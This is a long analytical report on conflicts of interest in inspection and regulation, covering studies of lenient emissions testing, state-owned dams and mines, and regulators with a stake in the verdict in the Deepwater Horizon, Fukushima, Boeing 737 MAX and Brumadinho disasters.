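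*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. The researchers counted how many other facilities were within 0.2 miles of each one, or about two city blocks, and controlled for the model, age and mileage of the cars as well as the area and year. Each additional neighbour was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, leniency could only affect the small remainder. The researchers estimate that one extra competitor leads to a pass for about one in every 100 cars that should fail. They also found that owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, which gives garages a clear motive to be lenient.

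Cars might be cleaner in areas where garages cluster, in ways that the data do not capture. To test this, Bennett and colleagues examined 442 facilities run by city governments, universities, utilities and similar bodies, which test only their own fleets and have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these facilities did not rise with the number of garages nearby, although they did at garages open to the public.

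Another check compared cars built before 2001 with newer ones. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but this also resets the indicators that show whether the car is ready for testing. The older cars could pass with two indicators still unset and the newer cars with only one, so the older cars were easier to pass fraudulently. Competition had a significantly larger effect on the older cars. It had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to change garages. Together these checks make it hard to explain the results by cleaner cars alone.

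The fleet facilities also complicate the case against self-assessment. They test their own organisation's vehicles, yet those with no neighbours had a pass rate about 4.3 percentage points lower than comparable public garages. Fleet vehicles may get heavier use than private cars of the same age and mileage, but a utility that needs its vans to keep running may also want to know about faults. A self-assessor's incentives depend partly on whether it would suffer the consequences of a wrong answer, and a van's owner suffers more of them than the developer of a polluting factory does.

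New York's 0.09 points are the effect of one additional competitor. The whole effect of letting car owners choose and pay their inspector may be much larger. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York which estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Those studies used an older exhaust test that is easier to cheat. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. It seems unlikely that so many owners had repaired their cars at that moment.

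The link between competition and leniency also appears in Sweden, where the government designed the inspection market to discourage rule-breaking. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015 and found that stations in highly competitive markets were more lenient than those with less competition. Local pass rates might also affect competition, for instance if new stations opened where business was good, so the researchers used instrumental variables, a statistical method meant to separate cause from effect. Bennett and colleagues cite a parallel in bond rating, where ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

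### Why the findings differ

Some of the clearest contrary evidence comes from auditing. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between the fees auditors earned from a client for non-audit services and their willingness to issue a going-concern opinion, a formal warning that the client may not survive. *Does Size Matter?* found that auditors were more willing to warn about their larger clients.

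These results conflict with the bond study less than they seem to, because the studies measured different changes. S&P switched from charging the readers of its ratings to charging the companies it rated. The auditors were all working for the client already, so the fee study tested whether more money from that client added to any bias. Working for the client could bias auditors even if a larger consulting contract had no further effect. That would fit the experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents, whose private estimates favoured the client even on a fixed fee.

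The chance that a bad assessment will be exposed also varies. Investors will ask questions if a company collapses soon after its auditor gave no warning, but nobody can trace a city's smog to one dirty car that a garage passed. An environmental consultant's chance of exposure is probably closer to the garage's than to the auditor's.

The effect may also depend on how much room the assessor has for judgement. In the statin studies, industry sponsorship was associated with smaller measured benefits but more favourable conclusions, and Cochrane found that industry-sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less well with their own results. If wording is easier to slant than measurement, decisions about what counts as "significant" in an EIA should be among those more vulnerable to bias. This inference comes from other fields and does not justify applying Cochrane's ratio of 1.34 to an impact study.

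The measures in the table below have different units and baselines, so their sizes do not rank the fields from most to least biased.

| Field | Comparison | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statements (Singh and colleagues) | Significant effects before and after the developer's proposed measures | 425 of 447 no longer significant; no comparison by payer |
| Drug and device studies (Cochrane) | Industry sponsors and other sponsors | Favourable results 1.27 times as often; favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often |
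| Most-cited clinical trials, 2019–2022 | Industry funding alone and mixed funding | Results favoured the sponsor in 92% and 80% |
| Infant formula trials | Industry funding and other funding | Positive conclusions in 80% and 64%; not statistically significant |
| Animal studies of statins | Some industry sponsorship and none | Favourable conclusions in 95% and 75%, but smaller estimated benefits with industry money |
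| Bond ratings, payment (Jiang and colleagues) | S&P before and after it charged issuers, with Moody's as the benchmark | Up about 20% of a rating category; yields about 0.1 percentage points lower |
| Bond ratings, ownership (Kedia and colleagues) | Moody's and S&P's ratings of companies in which Moody's large shareholders had invested | Moody's more favourable, especially where the stakes were larger or older |
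| Emissions tests, New York (Bennett and colleagues) | One more facility within 0.2 miles | Pass rate up about 0.09 percentage points, or about one in 100 cars that should fail |
| Roadworthiness tests, Sweden (Habte and Holm) | More and less competitive markets | More lenient where competition was high |
| Company audits (DeFond and colleagues) | Higher and lower fees for non-audit services | No link with going-concern opinions |

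## What happens when the authority that approves a project owns part of it?

A regional government that owns 30% of Arle Hydro gains if its own officials approve the company's dam, much as a garage that inspects a car gains if the customer returns. But the region also answers to the people who live below the dam, while a garage has no such duty to people who breathe the car's fumes. Supporters of public ownership can therefore argue that it aligns the state's interests with those of its citizens, because a public owner has to take into account the harm to others that a private developer ignores. Whether this is true depends on how much of the gain and how much of the harm reach the state.

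### The share of the gain and the share of the harm

Suppose a project yields a profit of 100 and does harm worth 120, so the country would be 20 worse off. The state taxes profits at 20% and would collect 20. It bears only a quarter of the harm, or 30, because it pays for little of the damage and most of the victims live in a remote district with few votes. The state therefore refuses the project, which is the right decision for the country.

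If the state owns 51% of the same project, it still collects 20 in tax and also receives 51% of the remaining 80, which is 40.8. Its total gain of 60.8 exceeds the 30 of harm it bears, so it approves. In this example, any holding above 12.5% would have changed the decision. But if the state bore all 120 of the harm, it would refuse whatever its share, since even a sole owner gains only 100.

More generally, let t be the tax rate, s the state's holding and h the share of the harm that it feels. The state approves when

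[t + s(1 − t)] × profit > h × harm

The expression in square brackets is the state's share of the gain. If that share equals h, the state approves exactly those projects whose profit exceeds their harm. With no holding, the state in the example gets 20% of the gain and feels 25% of the harm, so it is slightly too strict and would refuse a project with a profit of 100 and a harm of 90. With a 51% holding, it gets 60.8% of the gain and is far too lenient. It would approve a project with a profit of 100 even if the harm were 240.

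The claim about alignment is therefore correct in some circumstances. Suppose the profit is 100, the harm is 60, and the state bears all of the harm. Without a holding, the state would gain 20, lose 60 and refuse a project that would leave the country 40 better off. With a 51% holding, it would gain 60.8 and narrowly approve. Public ownership can help when a state is too cautious because it bears the damage but receives little of the profit. It makes matters worse when the profit goes to the treasury and the damage falls on people the government can ignore. The second situation seems more common with large dams and mines, which tend to be far from the capital.

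The formula leaves out jobs, cheaper electricity and political credit, which a government can gain without owning any shares. The example also assumes that the state got its shares for free. If it had to buy them at full price after the approval, the dividends would only repay what it had spent, and the shares would add little to its motive to approve. If it had already paid for them, a refusal would wipe out its investment, so the motive would be at least as strong as in the example.

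### State shareholdings: Bakun and Ok Tedi

The Bakun dam is in Sarawak, a Malaysian state on Borneo. In 1994 the federal government awarded the 2,400-megawatt project to Ekran, a private company. The Sarawak government was to take a minority stake in the company that would own the dam. The reservoir would cover an area about the size of Singapore and displace around 10,000 people, most of them indigenous.

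Malaysia's federal EIA rules let the public see an impact study and comment on it before approval. Sarawak's own newer rules left public participation largely to the state's discretion. In 1995 the federal environment minister exempted Sarawak from the federal rules and backdated the exemption to September 1994. A Sarawak state board then reviewed the study Ekran had commissioned and approved it in stages, with conditions.

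Three local residents sued, and in 1996 the High Court ruled the exemption invalid. The Court of Appeal reversed this in 1997, in *Ketua Pengarah Jabatan Alam Sekitar v Kajing Tubek*, mainly because the Malaysian constitution gives Sarawak control over its land and rivers. That argument was serious and might have succeeded even if Sarawak had stood to gain nothing. Backdating the exemption looks less neutral, because it removed a right to comment from people already facing eviction. Ekran lost the project after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, and a federal company finished the dam. Sarawak's state-owned electricity company later bought the dam, so the government whose board approved it now owns all of it.

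In Papua New Guinea, the state held 20% of the Ok Tedi copper and gold mine when production began in 1984, and later 30%. The Australian company BHP ran the mine. The original plans included a dam to hold back the tailings, the finely ground rock left after processing. A landslide destroyed the dam's foundations in early 1984. The government let the mine open without the dam, at first as a temporary measure, and later dropped the requirement. The mine then released tens of millions of tonnes of tailings and waste rock a year into the river system. This waste smothered fish habitat and killed forest along the banks.

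Dividends were only part of the state's motive. The mine also paid taxes and royalties and produced a large share of the country's exports. This revenue and these exports mattered even more after a rebellion closed the Panguna mine on Bougainville in 1989. A government with no shares in the mine might well have made the same choice.

Villagers sued BHP in Australia over damage from the Ok Tedi mine. Papua New Guinea's parliament responded in 1995 with a law against bringing such compensation claims in foreign courts, and BHP settled in 1996. In 1999 BHP acknowledged that the damage was much worse than it had predicted. The company came to favour early closure, while the government wanted the mine to continue. BHP owned more of the mine than the state did, but lawsuits and bad publicity at home had put it under more pressure over the damage. It gave up its 52% holding in 2002, and the state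 took full ownership in 2013. Many downstream communities had also agreed to the mine continuing in return for compensation, so it is harder to say that the government simply overrode the victims. By then, though, much of the damage had already occurred, and closure would have ended the payments.

### Chalillo: a stake by contract

A government can have a large interest in a project that somebody else owns. According to the Chief Justice's 2002 judgment, published by the Belize Judiciary, the Canadian company Fortis held most of the shares in Belize Electric Company Limited (BECOL), the developer of the Chalillo dam in Belize. The government wanted the dam because Belize depended on power imported from Mexico, which cost five times the ordinary rate at peak periods. It also signed a franchise agreement that gave BECOL unusually wide waivers and indemnities.

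The Department of the Environment made the decision on the advice of a 12-member committee. Ten of its members worked for the government, and the head of the department chaired it. The facts come mostly from *Belize Alliance of Conservation Non-Governmental Organizations v. The Department of the Environment* (2004), a ruling by the Privy Council in London, which was then Belize's highest court of appeal.

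BECOL commissioned the impact study from Amec, an international engineering group, and Canada's foreign aid agency paid much of the cost. The study, about 1,500 pages long, openly described the main harm, which was that the dam would flood nearly 10 square kilometres of river valley, home to tapirs, a rare crocodile and nesting scarlet macaws. The Natural History Museum in London wrote a blunt report on the wildlife. One of that report's editors then wrote to every committee member that the damage would be irreversible and that no effective mitigation was possible.

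The study, though, wrongly described the valley floor as granite. A government geologist on the committee doubted this, went to the site with a pick and hammer, and concluded that it was sandstone. Amec's geologist insisted that it was granite. On 9 November 2001 the committee voted 11 to 1 to clear the project anyway and let an independent survey settle the rock type. It also voted to consult the public only after the decision, with all ten officials in favour and the two members from non-governmental organisations against. One of those two members supported clearing the project.

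Twelve days later the government signed its agreement with BECOL, and early in 2002 it began building the access road. The department did not formally approve the dam until 5 April. In May the independent geologists reported that there was no granite at the site. They considered the site suitable for a dam, provided the design allowed for some weak shales and a major fault about 550 metres away. BECOL asked them to delete the warning about the shales from the report and to remove or qualify the word "major". The environmental groups challenging the approval received the report only days before the final appeal hearing in December 2003.

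The Privy Council rejected the challenge by three votes to two. For the majority, Lord Hoffmann said that an impact study need not resolve every issue, and that the error would matter only if it made a significant environmental difference. None of the geologists had doubted that the site could support a dam, and an engineer for Amec said the design depended on laboratory tests of the rock's strength, whatever the rock was called. The majority also rejected the claim that the department was biased, because it thought the claim had come too late and also that the early agreement and road did not show a closed mind. It said the department was making "a political decision about the public interest", so it did not have to be as impartial as a judge.

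Lord Walker, with whom Lord Steyn agreed, would have quashed the approval. He described the government and BECOL as "in effect partners in an important public works project". He concluded from this that both owed the courts candid disclosure, not that the decision was biased, and he found that they had failed to provide it. The head of the department swore that he had first seen the independent report on 1 December 2003, about 19 months after its authors signed it. Lord Walker did not believe parts of the official's evidence. He also objected that the dam's design was being changed and the public had no way of knowing how.

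The majority may well have been right that the dam could stand on sandstone. The dissent seems stronger on whether people could check the decision, since the two parties that wanted the dam held the documents needed to check it. Hershowitz (2008), who had campaigned against the dam, argues in *A Solid Foundation* that what happened afterwards supports the dissent. When the dam opened in November 2005, a local broadcaster reported that the electricity company would still seek a price rise. This is at most weak evidence for the dissent, because electricity prices can rise for many reasons.

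The case does not prove that the government's interest changed the outcome. A civil servant found the error, which suggests that officials can judge a project independently even when their employer wants it. But he then voted for clearance, and the government had committed to the dam before the survey he prompted was finished.

### Guyana: officials with duties on both sides

Guyana's gas-to-energy project, a publicly funded scheme costing over US$2 billion, includes a 300-megawatt gas power plant. In January 2023 the country's Environmental Protection Agency decided that the plant did not need an environmental impact assessment, so there was no impact study for anyone to dispute. The public had 30 days to appeal to the three-member Environmental Assessment Board.

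Simone Mangal-Joly, an environmental advocate, described the members' other roles in a letter to Kaieteur News (2023), a Guyanese newspaper. The chair ran the Guyana Energy Agency, which oversees the development of energy projects, and was a director of the power utility that had helped prepare the application. His wife was a director of the company that had applied for the permit. The second member was the most senior civil servant in the natural resources ministry, which was promoting the project. The third led a division of the same ministry.

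The chair had a family interest through his wife's directorship, and he could withdraw from the case because of it. The senior civil servant would have had a conflict even if he owned nothing, because his ordinary job was to advance the project and a successful appeal would have set back his own ministry's work. Mangal-Joly pointed out that if both men withdrew, the only person left to decide would be another government employee.

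She said both men took part in the public hearing on 22 March without acknowledging a conflict. In May, Kaieteur News (2023) reported that the board had not yet decided. Her letters give only one side, and they show that the members had competing duties but not that they misjudged the appeal. The appointments are still hard to defend, since she says Guyana had qualified people in universities and elsewhere.

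### Browse: private shares in a public project

The Western Australian government was the official developer of a liquefied natural gas precinct at James Price Point, which was to process gas from the offshore Browse fields. As the developer, it had reason to want the precinct whether or not it held shares in the gas companies. Its Minister for State Development put the proposal forward in 2008. By 2012 the state's Premier held that post and was one of the project's leading supporters, according to Green Left Weekly, which sympathised with the campaign against it. The five members of the state's Environmental Protection Authority (EPA) assessed the proposal, and the environment minister, who served in the same government, made the decision.

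Four of the five regulators eventually stood aside, according to domain-b's *Majority of regulators barred from vote on $34-bn Australian LNG project* (2012). One had worked for the department that was proposing the precinct and had taken no part from the beginning. Two owned shares in Woodside, the company leading the gas venture, through their pension funds. The fourth worked for BP, another partner. The chairman completed the assessment alone, under a delegation that the environment minister had approved, according to Green Career's *WA receives advice on EPA*. He recommended approval in July 2012, and the minister gave it in November.

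The three members with interests in Woodside or BP had withdrawn too late. When someone raised the issue in 2009, the chairman ruled that they could take part fully because the developer was the state, not Woodside, and they did so until early 2012. In August 2013 the state's Supreme Court held that they should not have taken part, as the law firm Clayton Utz explained in *James Price Point environmental approval knocked out* (Mondaq, 2013). Woodside was the precinct's recognised first user and had supplied information for the assessment, and a project of this size would probably affect its share price. At many of the meetings, the law had disqualified most of those taking part, and at one important meeting it had disqualified everyone. The chairman had largely adopted the report from those meetings, so his recommendation and the minister's approval were both invalid.

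The ruling was based on the members' private financial interests, not on the state's much larger interest in the project, which recusal could not have removed. The state's role even helped obscure the private interests, because the chairman had relied on that role to conclude that there was no conflict.

Woodside had already shelved the project in April 2013, as Crikey noted, so the ruling had more serious implications for other developments. A review identified EPA decisions from 2002 to 2012 that might be invalid for similar reasons, according to LNG Industry's *WA introduces bill to validate EPA decisions*. Under the Parliament of Western Australia's *Environmental Protection Amendment (Validation) Act 2014* (2014), earlier EPA decisions with these defects count as having always been valid, except for the Browse approvals. There was a reasonable case for validating the other decisions,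 since companies had invested in reliance on approvals they had no reason to doubt. But it also meant that those projects did not have to be reassessed by members who had no conflict of interest.

### Do public owners obey environmental law?

The five cases attracted attention because they were controversial, so they can't show how public ownership usually works. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) is a larger study that compares how often publicly and privately owned facilities in the United States broke two environmental laws, and how regulators responded.

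The study used records from 2000 to 2011 for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act. Governments owned about 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it used records from 2010 to 2013 for 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. About 89% of these utilities were public. The analysis controlled for each facility's type or size and past violations, local income and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

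| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: breaking air pollution rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Power plants and hospitals: high-priority violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Power plants and hospitals: any sanction after a violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Power plants and hospitals: a fine after a violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
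| Water utilities: health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utilities: monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Water utilities: formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely | No |

The percentages are relative to the average, which makes some of the differences look larger than they are. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke air pollution rules in a given year, so a 9% increase is only about one percentage point. A public water utility would have about 0.02 more health violations a year than a similar private one. The evidence on violations is more consistent than the evidence on leniency, since among the measures of leniency only the difference in fines was statistically significant. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air pollution analysis to every type of facility with federally reportable emissions, public ones still had more violations, but the difference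 was no longer statistically significant.

Public facilities may also be harder to run. A city might end up with the water system that no company wants, with old pipes and a polluted source. Those conditions would explain health violations better than monitoring violations, which usually occur because staff did not take samples, test them properly or report the results. The gap between public and private facilities was larger for monitoring violations, so poor water sources are unlikely to be the whole explanation. An earlier study by Wallsten and Kosec found little overall difference between public and private water systems, but Konisky and Teodoro read its detailed results as broadly consistent with their own.

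Public water utilities did somewhat worse than private ones, which fits poorly with the claim that public ownership aligns the state with its citizens. A town that owns its water utility should feel nearly all of the harm from bad water, because its own voters drink it. Konisky and Teodoro argue that a public manager needs political support for higher charges to spend more on compliance, while a private utility can pass on the cost more easily. Voters notice a higher bill at once but may never hear about a missed water test. The share of harm that a government feels therefore depends partly on whether its voters know about the harm.

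The study is less informative about authorities that own what they approve. Local governments owned most of the public power plants and water utilities, while federal and state agencies enforced the law and generally received no dividends from the facilities they regulated. These agencies had other reasons to be lenient. The public they serve also pays the fines on a public utility, and a regulator can hardly close a town's only water supply. Officials may also sympathise with fellow public servants. If regulators are sometimes lenient without a financial stake, they might be more lenient with one, but the study did not test this.

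A public owner can also appeal to politicians. Konisky and Teodoro describe how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost several administrative and court battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption through legislation. Private companies lobby for exemptions too, but a government that wants a project may be able to grant one itself, as happened with the backdated order at Bakun.

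Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, list possible remedies, including subsidies to help public bodies comply, different incentives for regulators, more transparency and privatisation. Konisky warned against drawing simplistic conclusions from the study, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), and his warning seems most useful for privatisation. In the example, a state that sold its 51% holding would go back to refusing the harmful project. But Belize and Western Australia both pressed for projects that private companies would own or use, so selling the shares would not have made either government a neutral judge.

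## What happened when safety regulators or manufacturers had a stake in the verdict?

A safety agency can have a stake in the industry it regulates without owning any of it, for example when the ministry above it wants the oil or electricity the industry produces. Outsiders rarely see how this affects the agency's daily work. But after a disaster, official investigators can demand emails and question staff under oath, so their reports contain some of the most detailed evidence of these effects.

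Inquiries usually follow accidents, so these reports leave out the cases where nothing went wrong. If manufacturers' employees did part of the certification of nine in ten aircraft types, about nine in ten crashes caused by design faults would involve those types, even if the arrangement made no difference to safety. An inquiry can establish what an agency or engineer with a conflict of interest did, and sometimes that a different decision would have saved lives, but estimating how often such arrangements fail also requires counting the times they worked.

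### Oil revenue and the Minerals Management Service

The US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. The agency leased seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties and enforced safety rules on the rigs. On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil.

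President Obama's commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster concluded that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" since its creation, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Commission co-chair Bob Graham said that revenue had consistently taken priority over safety, as ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reported. The royalties went to the Treasury and other public funds, so inspectors did not earn more when companies drilled more wells, and any influence the revenue had on MMS came through its priorities and budgets.

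The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel’s Report* (2011) found that the cement at the bottom of the well had failed to seal it. BP's supervisors then misread a negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether anything leaks in. The commission's lawyers traced all the technical failures to management errors by the companies.

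They found less evidence tying the blowout to MMS's stake. No rule required the pressure test or set out in detail how to test the cement, according to the commission's text in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). These gaps are well documented, but the claim that MMS left them open for revenue is an inference. Some MMS offices had broken ethics rules in earlier years, but the lawyers found no evidence that such lapses contributed to the blowout. The blogger offshoreenergy highlighted this finding in *Noteworthy Macondo finding that has received little attention* (2011).

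A separate federal investigation found no evidence that MMS's regulations had caused the blowout. WRI's *Government Report on Deepwater Horizon Spill Fails to Recognize Its Own Responsibility* (2011) criticised the investigation for being too lenient on the government. The finding deserves less weight because it came from self-review. Official testimony in the Interior Department's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report* shows that a panel from MMS's successor agency wrote the volume on causes.

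The political scientist Christopher Carrigan has developed the main alternative explanation. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports that MMS had trouble passing what its regulators learned to the staff who collected royalties, which suggests to him that regulation hindered revenue collection, not the reverse. He also points to budgets that favoured revenue work over regulation, and in *Reform in Real Time* he describes a gradual political shift towards oil production in the years before the spill. The budget evidence fits either explanation, because Congress may have funded revenue work more generously because it brought in money.

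Carrigan's broader comparison of US agencies partly avoids the problem of studying only disasters. Agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse on average, but he thinks the difficulty of coordinating several tasks may contribute to this, along with conflicting goals. He therefore doubts that splitting the Minerals Management Service (MMS) would do much to prevent another spill.

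The Interior Department split the Minerals Management Service anyway, beginning in May 2010. A new office took over royalty collection. Graham and his co-chair William Reilly objected that the remaining functions still had the same boss, and in 2011 the department divided those as well. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took over leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over safety.

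It is hard to tell whether the split made drilling safer, because the department also tightened the rules on well control and blowout preventers, which could account for any improvement. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) still called for more robust and proactive requirements. US waters have not had another blowout on that scale, but this is weak evidence that the split worked. If such blowouts happen once every 40 years on average, regardless of who regulates the wells, there is about a 67% chance of seeing none in any 16-year period.

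The Interior Department has now partly reversed the reform. Its order of 10 July 2026, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, merges BOEM and BSEE, which again puts leasing and safety in one agency, but keeps royalty collection separate. The order argues that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operations, not the organisation of MMS. That is a fair summary of the lawyers' technical findings, but it omits what the commission concluded about the agency's incentives. Democratic members of Congress asked the government's auditors to examine the merger and a proposed 20% staff cut, according to the Office of Rep. Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. The new agency's director does not have to report on the inspection programme until a year after the order.

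### Nuclear regulators in Japan and the United States

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

The next year, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, according to the passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*. The commission also described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

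The strongest evidence is that NISA, the nuclear regulator, knew of the danger and didn't make TEPCO, the plant's operator, address it. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* says that both had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it, and gave no specific instructions. Some of the evidence of industry pressure concerns a different issue, radiation protection rules. GEPR (2012), a Japanese energy policy site, points to a passage that portrays NISA as captive to the utilities' lobbying over those rules. That lobbying shows that the utilities had influence, but it doesn't explain why nobody made TEPCO protect the plant against a larger wave.

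The commission did not isolate the effect of NISA's place in the economy ministry. Another body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was outside that ministry, yet it told operators in its 1990 design guide that they need not plan for a long loss of power. TEPCO also calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, but gave NISA that figure only four days before the disaster. A regulator in a different ministry might have been just as uninformed, although it might also have asked harder questions after 2006.

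In 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has its own commissioners and is attached to the environment ministry. In principle, its staff may not move back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because of a possible active fault beneath it, its first such refusal under the standards introduced after Fukushima. This shows that the authority can block a restart, though the standards had also become much stricter. The economy ministry has regained some influence since the 2012 reform. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on reactors' operating lives into a law that this ministry administers, although the authority still has to approve the safety of ageing reactors.

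The United States had separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation much earlier, without a disaster to prompt it. Under a 1954 law, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. In 1965 it updated a 1957 study of the worst possible reactor accident. The update projected a worse accident than the original had, and the AEC did not release the results until 1973. Public hearings that began in 1972 revealed that some of the AEC's own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work. The AEC division that developed new reactors also controlled funding for safety research on existing designs.

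These episodes show an agency using its control of research and publication in ways that helped the industry, but they don't show that promotion was always the motive. In 1974, Congress gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and put research and promotion elsewhere. It did so partly because the 1973 oil crisis had made it want a larger energy research agency.

Five years later one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's practices. The NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, which makes this finding less surprising. Separating regulation from promotion also doesn't stop a government from wanting more reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors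 within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners.

### Boeing employees with the regulator's powers

US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to people outside government. Large manufacturers have standing units of their own employees to do this work, under a program called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

The FAA certifies a new version of an existing Boeing airliner roughly as follows. Boeing applies to amend the aircraft's certificate and describes what has changed. The FAA decides which safety rules apply. Boeing writes certification plans, each explaining how it will show that one part of the aircraft complies. The FAA then decides which plans its own engineers will review and which it will delegate. Boeing's designers run the tests and write the analyses. On the delegated plans, other Boeing employees, called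 authorised representatives, check this work and decide on the FAA's behalf whether it meets the rules. A much smaller FAA office supervises them, and the FAA issues the final certificate.

The share of certification work that a regulator delegates to a manufacturer can change during a project. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

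The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speed and to move that part at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

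In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of the House Transportation Committee's investigation. Several authorised representatives knew about the slow response, but nobody told the FAA. In 2016 an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation, but these did not reach the FAA or lead to adequate design changes. According to Good Morning America, Boeing never classified MCAS as a safety-critical system, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny and possibly more pilot training.

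JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among five factors the committee blamed for these failures, along with commercial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), but it relies heavily on Boeing's own documents. These are good evidence of what the representatives knew and failed to pass on, but weaker evidence of why. Some representatives may have feared for their careers, while others may have assumed that the concern was not theirs to report.

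Delegation does not explain everything the FAA failed to learn. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022. A company can mislead even a regulator that reviews everything itself. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The best-known examples concerned rudder cables and lightning protection, which had nothing to do with the crashes, but they suggest that returning decisions to FAA staff would not have been enough.

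Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA approves each authorised representative individually and assigns advisers whom the representatives can contact directly. The act prohibits managers from interfering with the representatives' work. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates decisions about a critical design feature.

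An expert panel set up by the act examined Boeing in 2024. It found fewer opportunities than before to interfere with representatives or retaliate against them, but some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs. That seems a serious limitation, because a representative who delays an aircraft still depends on Boeing for a salary.

The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA in May 2025 for three years. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX jets, a task it had taken away after the crashes, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. Neither decision yet shows whether the 2020 rules would expose another problem like MCAS. The panel that blew out of a MAX in January 2024 was missing its bolts because of a manufacturing error, so the incident is stronger evidence about Boeing's factories than about how the FAA delegates design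 decisions.

### A paid certificate for the Brumadinho dam

Twice a year, the mining company Vale had to give Brazil's mining regulator a specialist auditor's declaration that its tailings dam at Brumadinho was stable, or it would have had to stop operations there, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, declared the dam stable in September 2018. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 272 people, counting two unborn children.

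Prosecutors accuse TÜV SÜD of something close to deliberate leniency for the sake of future business. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* reports that the company's staff found that the Brumadinho dam fell short of the required stability factor, which compares the dam's strength with the forces acting on it, and then switched to a different, faulty method of calculation. State prosecutors say internal emails from May 2018 suggest that the staff knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. According to TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*, the victims' lawyers say employees warned that TÜV SÜD could lose contracts with Vale if it refused to certify the dam.
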